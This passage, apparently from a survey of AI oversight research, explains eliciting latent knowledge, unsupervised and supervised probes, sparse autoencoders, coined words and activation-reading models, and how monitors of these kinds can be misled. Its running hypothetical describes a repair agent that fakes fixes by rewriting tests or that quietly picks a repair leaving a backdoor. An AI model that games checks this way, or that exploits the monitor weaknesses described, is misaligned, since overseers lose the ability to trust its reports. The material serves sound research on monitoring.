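A monitor may also be able to tell two states apart without being able to use the difference. Mahran points out that a system that can repeat its input word for word distinguishes every input from every other, however little it understands. Someone with a pile of encrypted letters can see that no two are the same without being able to pick out the threatening one. A complete log of a model's activations would distinguish all the states that a probe could, but a monitor couldn't use it to raise an alarm until somebody found a rule for reading it.

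A probe that detects a concept well may be a poor guide to changing it. Fel and colleagues compared two directions for the background in their bird pictures. One came from a probe trained to detect the background, and the other was the difference between the average activations for water and land. When they trained the model not to rely on the probe's direction, it classified about 80% of birds correctly in the worst-performing combination of bird and background. When they used the difference of averages instead, it classified about 90% correctly. An auditor with an accurate probe for an unnamed state could therefore warn that the state was present, but might not know what to change in the model to prevent the harm.

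## Getting a model to report what it knows in human terms

An alarm can work without anyone knowing what set it off, but the people who respond to it have to decide what to do. They will want to know what the model's internal state means for things they care about, such as whether a broken program has really been fixed. That requires a way to translate the model's concepts into theirs.

### Goals written for an outdated model of the world

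De Blanc (2011) studied an early version of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an agent has to translate its goal rather than answer questions. An agent's ontology is its model of its environment, including the objects and states it can represent. Programmers can write a goal in terms of those objects only if they understand them. If the agent later adopts a better ontology, the goal may no longer refer to anything. In De Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms.

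De Blanc rejects the alternative of defining the goal by sensor readings. Those stay the same when the ontology changes, but they are only a proxy for the world people care about, and the agent might manipulate them.

De Blanc proposes mapping each new state to the old states it most resembles, so that the agent can keep using its old goal. In his example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, and it then learns that there are five. De Blanc's program looked for the map that let each model best reproduce the other's predictions. The map matched each end of the corridor with the same end in the old model, and the new middle square about equally with the two old middle squares. Only the right-hand square matched the old target, so the agent's goal was still to reach the right-hand end.

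The same map would have translated a different goal less accurately. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left, the map would have given the new second square a value of 1 and the new middle square a value of about 0.5, although the agent's original values were all either 0 or 1. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies.

### The diamond in the vault

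Overseers need a similar map when they ask questions in human terms but the model's information isn't in those terms. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report that information in human terms. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

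Some of these plans would be too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera, while the footage still looked perfect. To predict that footage accurately, the predictor would probably have to represent the tampering somewhere. This is roughly what Christiano and colleagues mean by knowledge: the predictor has a feature that reliably tracks a fact and improves its predictions.

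They therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases they can't check.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it in human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

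| Case | Is the diamond there? | Does the footage show it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Obvious theft | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| Hidden theft | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters disagree only about the hidden theft, which people can't label correctly. If the training data include such a case, people will label it "yes", and training will push the reporter towards the human simulator. For example, if ten of 10,000 labels are wrong because the footage misled people, a perfect direct translator would have ten answers marked wrong, while a perfect human simulator would have none.

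Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and having an AI critic point out how people might be mistaken. Better labels would remove the simulator's advantage, but the two reporters would still score the same. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related general result, that tests of behaviour can't single out one explanation of a model when several predict the same test results.

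### Three attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues propose training strategies and then look for situations where each would fail. They want a method that works however a model turns out, so a counterexample can be unlikely as long as it is possible.

One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would make mistakes on these examples. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9 while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter could still pass by simulating an observer who checks all hundred. That reporter would miss an attack that relied on an effect in the camera's transistors that no person understands.

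Another strategy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator must model how people interpret footage, whereas a direct translator for one question needs only to find the relevant concept. However, the simulator's size stays fixed because it depends on people, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes a million numbers to specify, and the translator takes 300,000 for each level of description between the predictor's physics and everyday objects. The translator is then smaller with three levels (900,000) but larger with four (1.2 million). The disagreement between Wentworth and Yudkowsky matters here because the penalty would favour honest reporting if human concepts had short translations.

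Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising a reporter for using information that the predictor computes late. The predictor has to compute where the diamond is before it can compute the footage, so a direct translator could answer sooner than a reporter that relies on the footage. Their counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer earlier than a direct translator.

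These counterexamples show that none of the strategies is guaranteed to work, but not how often a reporter would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that even the simplest training would produce a direct translator. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### When the concepts do not line up

ARC's announcement of the report described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. If the predictor has one feature for the diamond being in the room, the direct translator can be a simple probe. If the predictor represents only what is at each point in space, the translator has to search those points for a diamond, which takes more work but is still easy to specify. A predictor might also forecast events from principles about whole societies that leave out what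 any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, where the predictor's workings don't resemble anything a person would call an abstraction.

Mismatched concepts also make it harder to get better labels. AI assistants could help people label harder cases by teaching them what the predictor has learned. But explaining a piece of knowledge may take far more work than training a network that has it. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a program that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why it folds that way.

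People might instead search directly for the model of the world that best predicts the footage, and adopt it themselves. That model might leave out diamonds and thieves, just as de Blanc's quantum ontology left out atoms. Anyone who adopted such a model could predict every frame of the video and still not know whether the diamond was there.

Part of the problem would remain even if the model's concepts matched human ones perfectly. Suppose the predictor has one feature for "the diamond is in the room" and another for "people think the diamond is in the room". The two features coincide in the cases that people can label, so a probe could end up reading either one. People already have words for both concepts, so a lack of words doesn't cause this problem.

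### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave a language model two versions of each, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". From the activations for each version they subtracted the average for that answer, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the last word. They then trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising

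(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of these sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels.

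Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations contained correct answers that the model did not give. However, the results were similar when the added questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They did not test CCS on models that were lying.

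*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can satisfy the CCS formula perfectly without tracking truth. The probe can instead track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. If it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, the total is exactly zero, the best possible score. The proof shows only that such solutions exist. Which one training finds will depend on what is most prominent in the activations.

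To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS and two simpler methods that use no labels did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word every time.

When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods might have detected only whether her word matched the answer that followed. In a subtler test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then predicted her answers on texts about companies, while generally classifying other texts correctly. The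 two simpler methods mostly predicted the right answers.

Alice's opinions pass the consistency test because a person who believes a statement usually rejects its negation. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text, so the truth is only one of many consistent sets of answers in its activations. What an overseer would believe is another such set, and a probe that found it would be a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a statement, their wording, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

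### Models trained to give wrong answers

Probes trained on correct labels have done better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the models had to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

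Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on prompts with "Alice" and tested them on prompts with "Bob". They measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one. To judge the result, they worked out the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict the wrong answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%. The average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling was 0.87, so recovering 75% means a score of a little under 0.8. CCS recovered 54% in the same test, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the examples together, as its designers had intended.

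An anomaly detector did even better. Trained only on Alice's easy questions, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. It could flag an answer as suspect but could not provide the right one.

These results are encouraging for cases where the model's output is wrong but its activations contain the right answer. But in this experiment, the main risk was that a probe would learn what the model will output instead of the truth, whereas in the vault example the risk is that it learns what a person would believe. A closer test would use a character who answers easy questions correctly and hard ones as a mistaken person would. A probe trained on the easy questions could then learn either the truth or the character's beliefs, and only the hard questions would show which it had learned.

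The models are also old and small, with at most 12 billion parameters. The questions involve familiar ideas such as addition, so the experiment provides no evidence about concepts that people lack.

### Training the model itself to report

Some newer methods change the model instead of adding a probe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first leaves out. Because the second persona is part of the model, it can use the model's internal states directly. The argument for this draws on earlier findings that a model explains its own computations better than other models do.

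*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the two reporters more directly. The model trains under oversight that ranges from poor to better, and it receives information about how good the oversight is. After training, developers ask it to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will learn how answers should change as evaluators miss less, and continue the pattern beyond any evaluator people can provide.

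The same ambiguity could return at that last step, because a model might continue the pattern towards the truth or towards what an extremely careful person would conclude. Both would fit training with a range of human evaluators, and they would give the same answers until the model knew something that no amount of human care would uncover. The strategy of using the operator's labels failed in this way against the reporter that checked all hundred software weaknesses. A second persona has a similar problem if people can check its reports only in cases they understand.

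Researchers can test for this by withholding information they have. Mallen and colleagues describe a design called sandwiching, in which a method may use labels only from people who know less than the model. Experts who know more than the model then check the results, and would notice if the method reported what the less knowledgeable people believed. The test becomes impossible once no expert knows more than the model.

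### Would a few human concepts be enough?

A monitor may not need to translate everything a model represents. Christiano and colleagues aim only for "narrow elicitation", getting correct answers to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. If a thief removes the diamond by a method people can't understand, an honest "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?" is enough to reject the plan.

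The most important questions for overseers are about why things look normal. A chair may look the same as it did a minute ago because nothing has happened to it, or because someone has replaced it with a copy. Overseers can learn that the ordinary explanation is false without understanding how the chair was replaced. For the agent that repairs programs, they could ask whether the tests pass because the fault is gone. The honest answer is "no" if the agent has rewritten the tests, faked the results or used a trick that nobody has thought of.

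This is a good reply to the weakening argument, since a model could have a million machine-only concepts and still give a reliable answer about the fault. If Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts, the approach will work better for physical things than for deception, which depends on what a model represents about its own aims. Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask about the diamond rather than whether the AI is lying. If the repair agent wrote that it had fixed the fault but a reliable reporter answered that it was still there, overseers would have reason to investigate without a probe for deception.

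Restricting the questions should also make the direct translator simpler. If it answers only one question, it has to translate only the concepts in that question, while a human simulator may still need a broad model of how people interpret evidence. But either reporter is still possible, because "Has anyone been harmed?" and "Would a person think that anyone had been harmed?" have the same answer whenever people judge correctly.

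A reporter can also report only what the model has worked out. The vault's predictor forecasts the consequences of each plan, but an agent might repair a program without representing what will happen to its users. According to Burns and colleagues, CCS similarly requires the model to actively evaluate whether a statement is true.

### Harm that the few concepts miss

Overseers who lack a concept for the cause of a harm may still be able to ask about the harm itself. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while their AI represents viruses. These overseers can't ask a question that would identify a healthy-looking carrier at a party, but they can ask whether the guests will be ill next week. An honest answer would protect them even if they never learned about viruses.

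This works only if people would recognise the outcome as harm and the model can foresee it. In another of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer sincerely decides to spend their life making paperclips. Nobody is injured or imprisoned, and the viewer approves of the result. Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation would not catch this, because it can't distinguish a clever plan from random events when the plan works in ways people don't understand.

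A monitor could therefore miss harm from a machine-only concept if the concept let a model choose between options that look equivalent to people, and the effects of that choice either came too late to forecast or changed the people who would judge them. The marketer's advertisement has both kinds of effect.

Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible futures. Suppose a viewer could have seen any of a thousand advertisements and had no reason to prefer one. If 999 of them lead to futures in which the viewer thinks a life of making paperclips would be a waste, the one future in which the viewer approves of that life should count for little. This comparison doesn't require anyone to know how the advertisement works. But it does require the AI to answer questions about many futures that never happen, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it could.

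The verdict people reach in most futures can also be wrong. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, the people judging in most futures would have gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to futures in which people live in conditions like those they are adapted to, and they say the whole idea needs much more work.

The repair agent could cause harm in a similar way. Suppose it has a hundred ways to fix each fault that all look equally good to reviewers, but one of them will let attackers in after an update planned for next year. An agent that chose at random would pick the dangerous repair about once in a hundred jobs. If the repair agent picked it in thirty jobs out of a hundred, auditors would have strong evidence that something was steering its choices, even if they didn't know what. But they could count those thirty only after discovering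 what the update did. Until then, every repair would pass both of the obvious checks, because the fault was gone and nobody had been harmed yet.

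## Describing internal states that have no word

Auditors who noticed that the repair agent kept choosing the dangerous repair would want to find the internal state behind that choice and explain it to others, such as a regulator. To put a state into words, researchers can learn a dictionary of features and label its entries, teach the model a new word and ask what it means, or train another model to describe activations. All these methods can produce words even when no existing word fits, so overseers need a way to tell a good description from a bad one.

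### A dictionary learned from activations

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a list of features and rebuilds each set of activations from a few entries in the list. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write it like this, where x is the original activations and x̂ the rebuilt ones:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

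x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line scores x against every entry, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. The second multiplies the remaining entries by their scores and adds them up. Training adjusts the weights (W) and the offsets (b) to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + S(f)

The first term is the squared error, and S penalizes using many entries at once. The basic design in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a ReLU for σ. In a later design, σ keeps only scores above a threshold, and S is a constant λ times the number of scores it keeps.

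Suppose the network that represents three colours with two activations has a dictionary containing red (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), with offsets of zero, a threshold of 0.4 and λ of 0.1. A green patch scores 1 against green and −0.5 against the other two. Only green passes the threshold, so the dictionary rebuilds the patch exactly, and the total is 0.1 for using one entry. A yellow patch, with activations (0.5, 0.87), scores 0.5 against both red and green. The dictionary rebuilds it at half strength, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Adding 0.2 for using two entries brings the total to 0.45.

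We can now add a fourth entry, (0.5, 0.87), and raise the threshold to 0.6. The yellow patch scores 1 against the new entry and only 0.5 against red and green, so its total falls to 0.1. The totals for the other three colours stay at 0.1 each. If yellow patches are common, training will favour this dictionary, even though yellow is not one of the three features the network was built from. An entry is a pattern that helps rebuild the activations with a low total, and researchers have to find out separately whether the model uses it.

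### Labels written by machine

Nothing in the training makes the entries readable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that unreadable entries would satisfy the formula just as well. After training, a person or a language model labels an entry by looking at the inputs on which it was most active and writing down what they have in common. Researchers then check how well the label predicts where the entry will be active in new text.

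A wrong label can do well on this check. Suppose an entry responds to changes that make a failing test pass without fixing the fault, and most of those changes happen to be in test files. A language model might label it "edits to test files". If 100 of 1,000 passages activate the entry, and test files are involved in 90 of those and 20 of the other 900, the label is right about 970 passages. But if the agent later starts making tests pass by altering configuration files, the entry will still activate and the label won't predict it. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers who first automated this kind of labelling acknowledged that the check can't distinguish a label that captures what an entry does from one that captures something correlated with it.

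A label based on the strongest examples may also fail on weaker ones. Engels and colleagues therefore tested machine-written labels separately on passages where an entry was inactive and on passages from each tenth of its active range. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a language model to write a label from the entry's direction alone, without example passages.

Changing a feature inside the model is a more demanding test of its label. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong label would probably have predicted the wrong answer. However, the features came from a second network trained to imitate the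 model, and tracing them took a lot of human work for each prompt.

If no word fits an entry, the labelling model will still write a label, usually one that names the nearest familiar idea. A poor prediction score is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the entry is a machine-only concept, a meaningless mixture, or an ordinary concept that the labelling model failed to recognise.

### What a dictionary fails to rebuild

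Engels and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to rebuild. The amount of dark matter depends on how many entries the dictionary has and how many it can use at once. Larger dictionaries leave less of it, but Gao and colleagues had earlier found that the error follows a curve that levels off above zero.

Engels and colleagues studied this error in three language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activation vectors. Using only weighted sums of the values in the original activations, they could predict between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors, and between 70% and 95% of the variation in their size, depending on the dictionary. Pure noise would not be so predictable. Larger dictionaries also tended to do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones.

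The predictable part of the error probably includes features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. If the colour dictionary had no entry for blue, its error would grow with the amount of blue, and a weighted sum could partly predict that. A larger dictionary could add the missing entry. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed about the same size in larger dictionaries that used the same number of entries at once. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on this remaining error, it rebuilt the activations less well and its entries were harder to interpret.

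When researchers replace a model's activations with the rebuilt ones, the model gets worse at predicting text, and the stubborn part of the error accounts for a share of the damage in proportion to its size. Some of this stubborn error might come from machine-only concepts that no short list of directions can capture, but nobody has shown that it does. Some may come from imperfect scoring, since a slower method of choosing scores reduced it very slightly. Overseers who read only the dictionary would miss whatever is in the remainder, but a probe could still find it in the original activations.

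Developers who have labels can therefore often do without a dictionary, as Google DeepMind did with its Gemini probes. Dictionaries are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to label. Researchers are still developing them, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reported early work on a "turn-averaged" version.

### Teaching a model one new word

The earlier proposal to coin words for machine concepts needs a way to attach a word to a concept that nobody can define. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) does this with examples. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add one new embedding to a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and freeze everything else, so the model's behavior is unchanged whenever the new word is absent.

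To teach the model a word for one-sentence answers, the researchers added "Give me a [new word] answer" to each of 700 questions. They then trained the word's embedding to make one-sentence answers more likely and the model's usual answers less likely. Without telling the model what the word meant, they then asked it for synonyms and a longer description.

The model might have made up its description, so they put the description into the prompt in place of the new word and measured the effect:

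share of gap closed = (result − usual) / (training examples − usual)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms for an early version of the new word. The researchers thought this was a mistake, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences, closing 65% of the gap between its usual answers and the training examples.

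Hewitt and colleagues later tested seven simple concepts. The longer descriptions in this table are summaries that Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote from Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word:

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
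| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words mostly worked, and so did many of the descriptions. But a high score doesn't show that a description expresses the same concept as the word. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, so it made answers worse than the training examples. Its instructions included replying with random words or strings of characters, which is wrong in a different way from giving a plausible but false answer.

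The summariser may also have contributed to the descriptions. Gemma's replies to the questions often showed the behaviour as well as describing it, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini sometimes identified the behaviour directly from the way the replies were written. For example, if the replies used "like" a lot, a summariser could work out what the new word meant even if Gemma could not describe its meaning.

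### Synonyms that work only for machines

Hewitt and colleagues call words such as "lack" machine-only synonyms, because they steer a model as intended but seem unrelated to the concept to people. Asking for "an unrivaled answer", for example, closed 25% of the gap for flattery. "Lack" also worked on another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. "Record", another synonym that Gemma gave for one-sentence answers, closed none of the gap, so the effect isn't just a response to any odd word in the request.

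Each new embedding starts training as a copy of an existing word's embedding, so some of Gemma's odd synonyms may describe that word as much as anything Gemma learned. The embedding for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these four closed more than 5% of the gap.

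The "lack" example is harder to dismiss. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, gives Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu, which consists mostly of single words such as "Mascarpone", "Coffee" and "Ladyfingers". The trained word produced the same clipped tone, but a plain request for a one-sentence answer didn't. So "lack" captured something about the trained word that the researchers' label had missed. Still, people who have seen the recipe can easily understand a "lack answer" as one that leaves out everything inessential, even though the concept had no name.

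Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. People have no everyday word for this quality and would find it hard to judge by reading. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. Developers can therefore control a model with a word for a quality that they can measure but would struggle to recognize.

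When no existing word fits, the gap between a word's score and its description's score shows how much the description leaves out. The word for frequent use of "like" scored 103% and its description scored 32%, so the description left out most of the effect. But the test measures what a model can do with the description, not what a person can. A synonym that only models understand could score 100% without helping a reviewer understand the concept.

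This method also requires that someone can already collect examples of the concept. According to the blog post, nobody has worked out when models can describe what they have learned, and models may be worse at describing concepts that are less closely tied to particular words.

### Asking another model about the activations

Another approach is to train a language model to read activations as part of its input. Pan and colleagues introduced this in 2024 as LatentQA, training models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles.

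An oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add a recorded activation vector, v, to the oracle's own activations, h, at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

This scales v to the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 2, the oracle receives h plus five times v.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples, all with known right answers. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it was told to take. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, it had to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations.

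Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on information that wasn't in the text, using models with planted secrets. In one set, each model had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, where the model followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

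At 21%, however, nearly four in five answers are wrong, and an overseer who didn't know the secret could not tell which ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists problems with current oracles, including invented answers, vagueness and no way to verify answers.

It also describes a subtler problem, text inversion. An oracle can use the activations to roughly reconstruct the text the model was reading, and answer from that. Suppose an auditor asks whether the repair agent regards its change as a real fix. The oracle might reconstruct the code from the activations and make its own judgment of the change. It would have the same fault as the human simulator in the diamond example.

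The oracles also learned from questions and answers in ordinary words, and nobody could have written either for a concept that has no word.

### Descriptions that a second model turns back into activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for correct answers. Their system uses two modified copies of the model they are studying. A verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation vector ĥ. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for texts that make this error small. The researchers report

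share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the descriptions give an error of 0.3, they explain 70%. For three Claude models, the trained systems explained 60–80%, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation did not survive the trip through English.

The formula doesn't require the text to be readable. To keep the text in English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for moving too far from their style.

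The descriptions have been useful in practice. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model suspected the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, the descriptions suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse and steered the model with the difference between the vectors reconstructed from the two versions. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

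Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions sometimes contained false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentioned. The general theme was usually right, so they look for recurring themes and confirm what they find by other methods.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that rebuilding an activation from a text only tests whether the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a passage about sailing" whenever the repair agent has faked a fix, and "a passage about gardening" whenever it has made a real one. The reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild both states perfectly, although both descriptions would be false. Keeping the text in fluent English makes it easier to read but doesn't prevent this problem.

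*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs of verbalizers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction relied on false wording, in artificial tasks where the researchers knew the truth. Two obvious changes to the training did not prevent this. For a publicly released system based on a Qwen model, the paper attributes successful reconstruction to the gist of the descriptions, which fits the experience of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

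*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an earlier result by Slava Chalnev, who invented the same method independently. His descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. It may therefore be better to base an alarm on the activations themselves than on descriptions of them.

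The objection also applies to claims about what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned testing more often during tests than during real use, and that making the tests more realistic reduced these mentions. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way. The experiments show that the system can distinguish tests from ordinary use, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

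Some evidence also suggests that the descriptions carry meaning. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations to form analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the target and rarely mentioned the subtracted word, which would be unlikely if they were an arbitrary code. The same systems also worked on lightly retrained versions of a model, and reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest one, so moderate drift need not make a verbalizer useless.

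Checking a description against a hidden fact gives stronger evidence than reconstruction alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays whose writers have one of nine native languages. The researchers ask a model for the writer's native language in 32 ways, giving it either the essay or descriptions of activations recorded while a model read the essay. If the answers from the descriptions are better, the descriptions contain something that the model wouldn't report when asked directly. But the test works only because people already have words for the answers, such as "Japanese" and "German".

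A strange description is hard to judge without a hidden fact to check it against. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a verbalizer that describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs. This is probably wrong, but the post does not call it false because it could reflect some underlying computation. Overseers would face this problem constantly with a machine-only concept. The nearest English description might sound absurd even if the verbalizer were working well, and overseers couldn't distinguish it from an invention by reading it.

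### States that are ready to become words

Some internal states are much closer to words than others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for states that make a model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later. Imagine raising one activation slightly and measuring the change in the model's final activations at that point and every later point in the text. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts:

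J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activations at the layer under study. Multiplying h by J, rescaling the result and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. Suppose raising an activation by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.03 in one prompt and by 0.01 in another. The effects are 3 and 1 per unit, so the average is 2. Averaging picks out states that generally prepare the model to output a word, rather than states that lead to it only in one context.

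Each word has its own direction. The J-space is the researchers' name for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions. About 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

This small share matters a lot for some tasks. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" internally without writing it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

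To check that the J-space was special, the researchers used a different method to find the state for each intermediate concept, then split that state into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping only the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials. The outside part contained most of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in only 28%. That figure fell to 6% when they also stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space later on.

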